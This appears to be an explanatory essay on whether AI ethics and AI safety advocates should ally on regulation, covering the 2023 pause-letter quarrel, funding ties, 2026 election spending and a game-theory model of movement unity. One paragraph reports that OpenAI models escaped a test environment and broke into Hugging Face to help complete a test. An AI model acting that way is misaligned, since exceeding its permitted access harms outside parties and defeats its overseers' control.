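# The case for a joint coalition of AI ethics and AI safety advocates

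## The two camps and what it would mean to unite them

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy that deal with harm from artificial intelligence. People in AI ethics work on harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and the lack of any way to challenge a machine's decision. People in AI safety try to prevent harm on a very large scale, above all from humans losing control of AI or somebody using it to cause a catastrophe. Both groups want governments to regulate AI, and neither trusts the companies to restrain themselves, but they have spent years criticising each other, often bitterly. Since 2023 a number of writers have argued that the two should fight for regulation together. Whether those writers are right depends partly on what "together" means and partly on some checkable claims about companies, laws and votes.

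### Where each camp came from

The two fields developed separately. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias and fairness, to critical theory, and to the social study of science and technology. The field's two main conferences date from 2018. Some of its best-known figures have worked at the companies they criticise. Timnit Gebru, for example, co-led Google's AI ethics team but lost that post in a dispute over a paper on the risks of ever larger language models.

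This camp fears harms like the one alleged in a lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, and every one of them rejected him, according to Lada, Neal and colleagues (2025), in *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*. Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its tools for scoring and ranking applicants penalise older people. In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for that step as low. A further decision in June 2026, which lawyers at Duane Morris discussed on their firm's podcast, did not settle the merits either, so the discrimination remains an allegation. Nobody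 disputes that Mobley was rejected each time and had no easy way to find out what part the software had played.

This kind of bias also changes as new models are released. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested how fourteen language models, acting as hiring screeners, treated paired applications, using more than 24,000 paired postings per model. Older models favoured White applicants, later ones favoured applicants whose names suggested they belonged to a minority, and models after those were closer to neutral. If a regulator tested one model once, the result would soon be out of date.

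AI safety has older roots in control theory, the mid-twentieth-century study of how to keep machines and processes on course. But today's community formed mostly around people who worry about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many of them came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, or longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive now. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that much of its work circulates as preprints and blog posts.

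The AI safety camp's central fear is an AI system that pursues a goal in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop. A small example came in July 2026, when OpenAI said that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them complete the test (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion, so this was nothing like a permanent loss of control, but the incident makes it harder to call the whole worry imaginary.

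### The quarrel of spring 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories would not, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They cited a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even the builders could understand or reliably control. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, and early signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher.

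Besides the pause that drew the headlines, the letter called for fairly ordinary regulation, including outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks to identify synthetic media, and new regulators.

The institute had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, in the letter's first footnote. Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors replied within days through the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023), which Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, told Reuters,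 "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

This is the distraction argument, which holds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention, money and law away from harms happening now. Researchers have since tested it in experiments. The DAIR reply also contains an objection that would stand even if attention were unlimited. The DAIR researchers wrote that language that treats software as a mind "misattributes agency" because it shifts responsibility from the companies that build and deploy a system to the system itself. If they are right, a regulator who worries about a system's intentions may overlook the company that sold it.

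Critics also argued, as Bristow and colleagues record, that warnings of extinction serve companies' commercial interests. Such warnings suggest that a product is immensely powerful, which helps a company attract investors and recruits, and they let executives present themselves as the only people able to protect the public. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined more than 350 signatories of a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Safety advocates took those signatures as evidence that even the people building AI were frightened, while many ethics advocates saw them as advertising.

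DAIR's claim that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" goes too far if taken literally, since the signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs and wanted liability. But the critics had a case on emphasis, because the letter's main text does not mention discrimination or the people who filter the worst outputs of these systems for a living. The Future of Life Institute addressed some of these omissions on the same day as DAIR's reply, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where it listed discrimination, harm to labour and environmental damage as deeply concerning and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive challenges".

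Apart from their tone, the documents of that week have much in common. Both sides wanted people to be able to tell synthetic media from real, and both wanted companies to answer for harm. Both also refused to leave the decisions to "unelected tech leaders", although DAIR added that academics should not make them either, and that migrants, gig workers, artists and content moderators should have a say. The disagreement over who counts as a legitimate voice has lasted. In September 2026, Scott (2026), writing for Truthout, criticised two open letters from the AI industry, one in favour of freely downloadable models and one in which employees of frontier AI companies asked for help in pacing development. Scott complained that both letters pointed towards the same future and left corporate power unquestioned, a criticism close to DAIR's three years before.

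### Are there really two camps?

Bristow and colleagues think the two-camp picture is itself harmful. They capitalise "Ethics" and "Alignment" (another name for safety work) to mark them as stereotypes, and they criticise nearly every term in use. "Short term" belittles problems that will last for decades. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a biased police system doesn't threaten the safety of the people it targets. "Ethics" is an odd name for only one camp, because longtermism, which the other camp supposedly believes in, is itself a position in moral philosophy.

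Their main point is that a person's opinion on one question about AI is a poor guide to their opinions on others. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies profit from talk of extinction, whether to release models openly, and how much anyone can steer the technology. Both the political left and right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. Many other groups also have a stake, such as security professionals, open-source developers, start-up investors and people in poorer countries.

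Bristow and colleagues accept that the two camps have real disagreements. They see the deepest one as how likely it is that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control. Safety advocates generally expect this, while ethics advocates consider it negligibly likely, if possible at all, in the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in values: safety work leans utilitarian and counts the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, whereas ethics work gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Feeling on both sides was strong enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals and thanked their helpers without naming them.

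This both helps and hinders an alliance. If many people hold a mixture of views, there are already go-betweens who publicly agree with the other side or disagree with their own. Bristow and colleagues call them "surprising validators". But a camp with no membership has no one who can negotiate for it. Only organisations can sign a platform or lobby for a bill, and an agreement between two of them binds nobody else. "The two camps" is still a usable shorthand for two clusters of people with different priorities, though many of them reject the label.

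### The third party

Both camps face opposition from the companies, investors and officials who resist binding rules on AI, some of whom see little difference between the two. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, point to a venture capitalist's manifesto, popular in Silicon Valley, that lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". By 2026 the opponents of regulation had a well-funded political arm, Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Andy Barr of Kentucky, a candidate it backs, favours preemption, a federal law that would override state AI rules.

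The boundary of this third party is blurred, though. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes a rival group, Public First, which spent more than $63 million in the 2026 midterm elections on candidates who favour stricter oversight. Part of its funding came from Anthropic, itself a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models). An ethics advocate may reasonably wonder whether a front funded partly by Anthropic really opposes AI companies. In 2023, when Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were asking for regulation, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* raised a related doubt, that rules that are expensive to follow suit large companies better than their smaller rivals.

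### Four degrees of unity

Calls for unity range from signing a joint statement to something close to a merger. An objection that defeats one proposal may barely apply to another, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of unity.

A merged movement would be a single community with common institutions and a common agenda. The closest thing to a proposal for one comes from research rather than politics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls for integrating the two communities through shared research programmes and venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh doubt that merging the communities or their worldviews is feasible, because their priorities and funders differ. Merging may also be undesirable, because separate groups pursue separate lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer to build bridges between particular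 research problems.

A standing coalition is a lasting alliance with its own organisation or platform, whose members keep their separate aims. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 comes close to being one. Hardin (2026) announced its 33 principles in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, on behalf of a group that included trade unions, conservative Christian leaders and AI researchers. The members did not have to agree on why AI worries them.

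An issue alliance is narrower still. Groups cooperate on one bill or demand, usually through a joint letter, and stop when that campaign ends. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice jointly asked for three specific US policies to address both present and future harms.

Groups take parallel action when they press for the same result, even if they have no contact with each other. For example, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases in the same week that the pause letter appeared. The AI Now Institute helped assemble an alliance within a single camp for a "People's AI Action Plan" against the White House's plan. Such an alliance can become part of parallel action if safety groups happen to oppose the same policy.

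Most proponents ask for a standing coalition or an issue alliance. Arnold and Toner, for instance, want the two camps to push for third-party audits (independent examinations of a company's AI), incident reporting and clear liability, each side for its own reasons. Such limited proposals avoid some objections, since nobody has to give up a belief about extinction or longtermism to support an audit law. Dilution is still a risk, because a group's own priority can get lost in the alliance's list of demands. That risk is greatest in a merger and close to nil in parallel action, which is one reason parallel action, the loosest form of cooperation, deserves more respect than it usually gets. If it would win the same laws, the case for anything closer is weak.

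### What the case rests on

The argument for a joint front has four premises. They are separate claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

1. The camps share an adversary: the same companies, left unchecked, produce the harms that both of them fear. Workday and OpenAI are already an awkward pair here, since one sells personnel software and the other builds frontier models. Many of the harms that ethics advocates study also involve deployers, the employers, police forces and welfare offices that use AI on people.
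2. They want the same policy instruments. It is easy to agree on the word "audit", but a test for age discrimination in a hiring tool is a different piece of work from a test of whether a model can get out of its enclosure.
3. They can win votes together that neither can win alone. For this to hold, each side has to bring legislators or voters whom the other could not reach, and must not drive away as many as it brings.
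4. Their split helps the opponents of regulation. Here it isn't enough that the camps quarrel and that industry wins. Industry has money and access of its own, and would win some of these fights against a perfectly united opposition.

The second and third premises are enough to sustain an issue alliance while a single bill is pending, but a standing coalition also needs the first, or something like it, to keep its members together between bills.

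## The shared-adversary argument: "We are fighting a shared battle" (2023)

The essay "We are fighting a shared battle" appeared in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that movement's discussion site. Its author, a researcher on solar geoengineering (schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space), disclaimed any expertise in AI governance. The essay suggested that people who disagree about nearly everything else to do with AI could still be up against the same few companies. Earlier proposals for bringing ethics and safety together had mostly concerned research, whereas this one was about politics.

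### The argument in steps

The essay wanders a little, but the argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems do harm because people choose to build them and put them in charge of things. If companies stopped developing them and everyone else stopped deploying them, both existential and everyday harms would stop.
2. A few companies make the most important of these choices, with hardly any outside check. In 2023 the author mainly meant OpenAI and DeepMind.
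3. This is true whether current models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them, or are close to superintelligence.
4. Both camps therefore want the same things: to slow or halt the riskiest research, to cool the hype, and to make governments and the public look much harder at whether anyone should build advanced AI at all.
5. The companies are too powerful for either camp to restrain easily on its own.

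Conclusion: the camps should form a broad political coalition and leave their scientific disagreements unsettled.

"We are fighting a shared battle" mainly argues that the same companies are imposing risks on people who never agreed to them, whether the models are parrots or close to superintelligence. If the models are parrots, giving them power over people is dangerous because they are unreliable, and companies use talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) to raise money and draw attention away from the damage. Even a stupid system could cause an existential catastrophe if a military connected it to nuclear command. If the models are close to superintelligence, the research itself is reckless.

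"We are fighting a shared battle" argues that regulating how people use AI while leaving research alone would fail in both cases. If the models are parrots, research still brings companies money and influence, which they can use to get bad products adopted. If superintelligence is near, a dangerous system is a threat as soon as it exists, because rules on its use can break down.

"We are fighting a shared battle" also argues that each camp had something the other lacked. Ethics advocates recognized the role of corporate power earlier and were better at debunking hype, while safety advocates may even have sped up AI development. Safety advocates could offer a sense of urgency, techniques that had already made chatbots better behaved, and the habit of asking how to govern a technology before it arrives. The coalition's tools would include competition law, copyright suits, liability for what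 AI systems produce, and controls on computing power.

### Geoengineering, modified crops and nuclear power

The author cited solar geoengineering as evidence that such coalitions can win, because a smaller and poorer coalition had halted its development for at least a decade. Other coalitions had constrained nuclear energy and, in some regions, genetically modified crops.

Geoengineering illustrates the mechanism. In 2021 a Harvard team dropped a planned equipment test over northern Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region. But nobody was earning much from geoengineering, so few people had reason to fight back. By contrast, Anthropic alone was worth about $1 trillion in late November 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

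Opponents of genetically modified crops took on large companies and won in much of Europe, but farmers in the Americas kept planting the crops. A regional win like that helps against discrimination, since a European ban on a biased hiring tool protects European applicants. It helps much less against losing control of AI, because a model trained elsewhere could still threaten everyone. Campaigns against nuclear power also succeeded in some places and not others. High costs and frightening accidents helped those campaigners.

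A commenter on the essay, who mentioned the US Department of Defense in a disclaimer, thought a larger problem was that the United States and China both treat AI as a core national interest. Governments had let these technologies stall, the commenter argued, because none of them was a core national interest. The author suggested bioweapons as a possible counterexample and doubted that general-purpose models would be very useful to armies. The author added that governments might also come to see the companies that own such models as a challenge to their own power.

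The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 bears on both halves of that reply. According to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), the Pentagon ordered the company to allow its model Claude to be used for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and the Trump administration put the company on a national security blacklist. The Pentagon then made a deal with OpenAI. So a government did move against an AI company that defied it, as the author had thought possible, but it did so because it wanted the technology for military use.

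### What the commenters objected to

Other commenters disputed the idea that the camps want the same things. One imagined bringing together ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models for dangerous abilities, and a hypothetical "AI Ethics Evals". The two would agree that evaluations matter but disagree strongly about which ones to run. The same commenter worried about dilution and said that people in a coalition may keep quiet about ideas their allies would find weird. Another reader replied that allies also bring knowledge, so the net effect on people's thinking isn't obvious.

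On evaluations, the author wanted to do both sorts, and as many as possible, because each one slows the companies down. I doubt this would reassure an ethics advocate. Someone who has spent years working out how to test hiring software wants the test to be good at finding discrimination, and would be right to question an ally who values it mainly as an obstacle. Elsewhere on the movement's forums, a commenter had already complained about safety-minded people who propose rules for narrow AI systems purely to buy time.

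The more serious objection was about the size of the harm. One commenter argued that if models are parrots, the expected harm from developing them is much smaller, so the benefits are more likely to outweigh it. Wind farms, for example, aren't bad overall just because they hurt wildlife.

The objection matters more for some policies than for others. Suppose a rule prevents harm worth *H* but sacrifices social benefits worth *C*, so it is worthwhile when *H* is greater than *C*. A duty to report serious incidents has a small *C*, so it is probably worthwhile whichever camp is right about the models. Halting the training of larger models has a large *C*. A halt is easily worthwhile if *H* includes a real chance of extinction, but it might not be if *H* consists only of the damage that mediocre software does. The camps can therefore agree on measures with a small *C* without settling their scientific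 dispute, but the dispute still matters for a halt, the essay's boldest demand.

The author replied that the gap in expected harm might not be so large, given the nuclear scenario, and that how much it matters depends on one's ethics. Many ethics advocates would reject this calculation, since the people who lose a benefit or a job to a bad system are rarely the ones who profit from it. The author also noted that the ethics camp was in practice more hostile to AI development than the safety camp, and said that the essay was for people who already think the current path is too dangerous. That narrower audience makes the argument easier to defend, but it also means that the argument doesn't establish how far to restrain the companies. The author's stated aim was modest: cooperation on substantially more than at present, though "not everyone, not all the time, not on everything".

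### A harm with no frontier developer in it

Premise 2 makes the adversary shared, and a case from the welfare system shows where it fails. In 2015 Australia's government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments automatically. A computer took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits.

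Suppose somebody earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims unemployment benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts that amount as undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits and demands repayment. The claimant then has to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips that are several years old. The government raised debts this way against hundreds of thousands of people before conceding in 2019 that averaged income alone was not a lawful basis for them.

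A halt to training larger models would not have prevented this, because the software only had to divide by 26, and there was no model to evaluate. Less hype about AI might have made officials a little more sceptical of automation, but they already had reason enough to automate because they wanted to save money. The measures that would have helped all bind the deployer rather than a frontier developer: a legal check before launch, a member of staff to look at each case, a duty on the agency to prove the debt, and a quick appeal.

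Robodebt is an easy case for a critic because it involved so little AI, but hiring software is a harder one. Derek Mobley's lawsuit concerns a vendor, Workday, but employers can now also screen applicants with general-purpose language models. The hiring experiments showed that the bias of these models shifts between generations, so a frontier developer's choices can affect who gets an interview. It would make sense to demand that developers test for such bias before release and warn customers when it shifts. But a rejected applicant would still have to seek an explanation or an appeal from the employer or the vendor.

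The essay is ambiguous about who the shared adversary is. Sometimes the root of the problem is unaccountable power, which describes a welfare agency well, and sometimes it is a small group of AI companies. If the adversary is unaccountable power in general, most ethics advocates will agree, but then there are thousands of adversaries, and a person worried about superintelligence has no special reason to fight over benefit offices. If the adversary is the AI companies, both camps have reason to fight them, though the companies are responsible for only some of the harms that concern the ethics camp. That portion is still large, since frontier developers contribute to all the harms that the DAIR researchers listed in their reply to the pause letter.

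### Whose side are safety organisations on?

Some critics on the ethics side object more bluntly that the safety camp is too close to the companies to fight them, because the two are tied by money, staff and belief.

The newsletter writer bradleclerc estimates in *Closing the Gap* that AI safety research received $110–130 million in external funding worldwide in 2024, about 60% of it from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation also supports Redwood Research, one of two organizations that OpenAI brought in after its models broke into Hugging Face. The foundation's chief executive expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are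 worth.

Anthropic has since gone public. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for a share, so nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. A safety group that depended on these gifts would have an awkward financial interest in Anthropic's share price.

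Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Shared beliefs are harder to document but may matter most. Safety advocates and the heads of AI companies tend to agree that enormously powerful AI is coming, and critics who regard that prediction as advertising see little difference between the two groups. Some of the closeness dates from a time when the companies felt more like research institutes. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a researcher who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 recalls feeling fairly insulated from its commercial side, and suspects that this would be harder now.

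Safety advocates have two replies, which are in tension. One is that working inside a company is useful. Karnofsky told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that some ways to reduce AI risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. The other is that the safety camp is separate from Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers think it is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic listed its shares, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters for a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had quit the company in September over safety.

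The second reply is the one that helps a coalition, and events of 2026 have made it more believable. Still, it only clears the people who have broken with the companies. An ethics group could reasonably ask a prospective partner who pays its staff. (Safety groups could ask the same in return, since several leading ethics researchers built their careers at Google and Microsoft.)

Another complaint is that the two fields were never united. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, made it in the title of a July 2023 post, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. A schism is a split in something that was once whole. Even Bristow and colleagues' *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which uses the word "schism", describes separate institutions and intellectual lineages, though it calls the two communities "overlapping". If Bender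 is right, ethics advocates have no former union to return to, and safety advocates can't treat a refusal to cooperate as desertion. This is a good argument against a merger that claims to restore a lost unity, but a much weaker one against an alliance, because allies needn't share a past.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders divided the AI debate differently in their 2023 essay on Schneier on Security. They described three factions: "doomsayers" who fear extinction, "reformers" who fight present harms, and "warriors" who talk about national security and competition, often with an eye to profit. According to their title, all three crave power. They sided mostly with the reformers and suspected the doomsayers of making a misguided bet on far-off dangers while many of them kept building the technology. Yet their remedy is close to the geoengineering researcher's. They wanted governments to return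 to the rules known to limit corporate power and to run a public AI project that would compete with the companies. So someone can thoroughly distrust the safety camp and still accept much of the shared-adversary argument.

### The industry divides

In 2023 it was fairly natural to treat "the AI companies" as one opponent. By the 2026 midterm elections, their money was funding both sides of the fight over regulation. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million opposing regulation, while Public First spent $63 million supporting it. Anthropic had given Public First $20 million by March, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported a personal gift from Amodei in July.

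The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the June primary. The victory cost Leading the Future a planned second gift of $25 million, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew after an outcry from the company's staff. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the industry's political committees were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

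In the general election, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, according to NDTV Profit. The comparison favors Leading the Future, which backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on frontier developers, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. The Colorado law, as passed in 2024, targeted discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. So a fund partly financed by a frontier developer helped elect a champion of the kind of law the ethics camp supports.

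NDTV Profit also describes both groups as "unabashed promoters of AI", largely funded by tech money. An ethics advocate who wants a fund without such backing might prefer Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates the AI industry supports. It spent just over $1 million campaigning against two candidates, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

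Then, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a plan for binding federal rules. It has five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and the government could block training or release. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

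The same day, Brockman and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, though Brockman has given $25 million to a group that fights most limits on AI.

Critics had already responded in September, when Amodei published a first, largely voluntary version. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believed that Amodei was sincere but thought that every proposal happened to benefit Anthropic. Karpf's best point was that evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of its salaries would end up applying for jobs there. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

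The November plan meets part of this, since evaluators would have legal backing, but their independence will depend on the details. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic from the safety side, supported most of the plan in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but raised similar doubts. He wrote that companies had not given evaluators the full access they promised, and that a careless company could easily fill in a meaningless risk report. He welcomed Amodei's insistence that a federal law should be a floor that states can build on, and that it should leave companies liable for harm they cause.

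David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attacked the plan from the other direction, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to its own advantage. Sacks argued that large companies with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that those costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. Schneier and Sanders had voiced a similar suspicion in 2023, so opponents of regulation are not the only ones to make this charge.

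The strength of the capture charge depends on which models the law covers. If it covers only the most capable ones, start-ups with small models have little to complain about. But the small custom models that Sacks wants to spare are also the kind that an employer or a welfare office is likely to use on people. A law limited to frontier models would answer much of the capture charge but leave many of the harms that concern the ethics camp to the states and the courts.

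## A mathematical model of divide and conquer: Park and Tegmark (2023)

Two groups with the same opponent might do just as well separately, or better. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023), both then in MIT's physics department, used probability theory and some game theory to work out when uniting helps. By "disempowerment" they mean that machines take over so much paid work that ordinary people lose first their economic and then their political bargaining power. They think resistance has been weak largely because current victims, such as illustrators who have lost their income, get no help from future victims, who haven't felt the effects yet.

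Tegmark has a stake in the paper's conclusion, since he is founder and chair of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and whose staff now includes a "Labor Outreach and Coalition Builder" and a liaison to faith groups. Anyone can check the algebra, so his stake is mainly a reason to examine the assumptions closely. Few people seem to have done so. Park and Tegmark posted the paper in October 2023 and last revised it that December. It remains a preprint, apparently without a published reply. Bristow and colleagues don't cite it in a review with more than 160 references, and Häggström (2024) doesn't cite it in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, an essay that ends by calling on the two camps to unite.

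### How the battles work

In the model, a "pro-human movement" wants to restrict AI to uses that help people in their work instead of replacing them, and an opposing movement wants no such restrictions. The pro-human movement has *m* parts and the opposing movement has *n*. The opposing movement is *s* times as strong overall, where strength combines money, staff, public support and morale. Each movement divides its strength equally among its parts, so if the pro-human movement has total strength *F*, each of its parts has *F/m* and each opposing part has *sF/n*.

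The two sides fight a series of battles, with one part from each side meeting at a time. A side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to the strength of its part. Let *x* be the strength of an opposing part divided by the strength of a pro-human part:

x = sm/n

The pro-human side then wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + x).

Mathematicians call this kind of contest a gambler's ruin. Two gamblers bet one coin per round until one of them has nothing left. Here the pro-human movement starts with *m* coins and its opponent with *n*, and a lost coin can be won back later. The rule for a single round implies that each extra coin a gambler holds adds *x* times as much to the chance of final victory as the coin before it did. So if the first coin is worth 1 unit, the next is worth *x*, the one after that *x*², and so on. Holding all *m + n* coins makes victory certain. The chance of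 winning with *m* coins is therefore the value of the first *m* coins divided by the value of all of them, which simplifies to

q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n))

If *x* is 1, every coin is worth the same, and *q* is just m/(m + n).

### When division helps

Suppose that the opponent has three parts. Putting *n* = 3 into the formula gives these chances of winning for a movement in one, two or three parts:

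| Parts in the movement (*m*) | Opponent half as strong (*s* = 0.5) | Equally strong (*s* = 1) | Twice as strong (*s* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

Against an opponent twice as strong, splitting in two cuts a movement's chance of winning by over a third, and splitting in three cuts it by nearly three quarters. Against an opponent half as strong, a movement does worst if it stays united.

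This happens because splitting makes each part of the movement weaker but also gives the movement more parts to lose before it is beaten. A side that is likely to win most battles benefits from a long contest, in which bad luck tends to even out, while an underdog does better by concentrating its resources on a few battles.

Park and Tegmark's Proposition 1 generalizes this. For any sufficiently large *s*, the movement's chance of winning is highest when it has one part and falls steadily towards zero as the number of parts grows.

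How large *s* must be for unity to be the better strategy depends on how united the opponent is. Against a single opposing bloc, one part does better than two once *s* exceeds 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.85 against three parts and about 2.5 against ten. The case for unity therefore holds over a much wider range of *s* if the industry acts as one than if it is fragmented.

The formula also suggests dividing the opponent. A bloc facing a single opponent twice as strong wins a third of the time. If that opponent breaks into ten parts, the bloc wins 80% of the time. This is a bigger gain than two blocs get by merging in the example above. Park and Tegmark hint at this strategy when they describe encouraging whistleblowers inside AI companies as the pro-human movement's own form of divide and conquer. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposite sides in the 2026 midterm elections,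 which may be a sign of division within the industry.

Park and Tegmark assume from then on that *s* is high, citing the large sums flowing into AI companies and research suggesting that AI capabilities will keep increasing. The money is a decent reason, but the research is evidence that AI will be able to replace workers, not that its makers will win a vote in a legislature. Nobody has a way to measure *s* in politics. The sums spent for and against regulation in the midterms would put it near 1, but election spending is only one source of power.

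Park and Tegmark also give a more general version in which *x* becomes x^(1/R), where *R* measures how random the battles are. The basic model has *R* = 1. With a large *R*, a much stronger part has only slightly better than even odds. If *R* is 3, the chances in the right-hand column of the table become about 0.30, 0.34 and 0.33, so one bloc does worse than two or three. Proposition 1 still holds, but the opponent has to be stronger before unity is best. Legislation seems fairly random to me, since a scandal or one senator's change of mind can settle a bill, so randomness weakens the result more than Park and Tegmark acknowledge.

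### Why members refuse to unite

The second half of the model is about whether members would choose unity even when it improves their chances. Each member pays a one-off cost *c* to unite. If the movement wins, the member gets a benefit *b* in every later period, for example every year. A benefit one year away is worth only e^(−r) times as much to the member as the same benefit today, so a high *r* means that the member cares little about the future. Adding up all future years gives a total of b/(e^r − 1). Uniting is worthwhile for a member if this total, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, is greater than *c*. A member therefore refuses when

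(1/(e^r − 1)) × (b/c) × (gain in q) < 1

When the two blocs face an opponent that is twice as strong and split into three parts, merging raises their chance of winning from 0.24 to 0.42, a gain of about 0.17. If *r* is 0.05, a benefit next year is worth 95% of one today, and merging is worthwhile when the yearly benefit is at least 30% of the one-off cost. If *r* is 0.5, a benefit next year is worth only 61% of one today, and the yearly benefit must be at least 3.7 times the cost.

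Park and Tegmark derive five causes of disunity from this inequality. Members are myopic if their *r* is high. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly links refusal to a low *r*, contradicting the inequality and the surrounding sentences.) They are naive if they underestimate the harm they would suffer if the other side won, which makes *b* look small compared with *c*. Collaborationists expect to gain from the other side's victory, so their *b* is negative and they refuse to unite even if uniting costs nothing.

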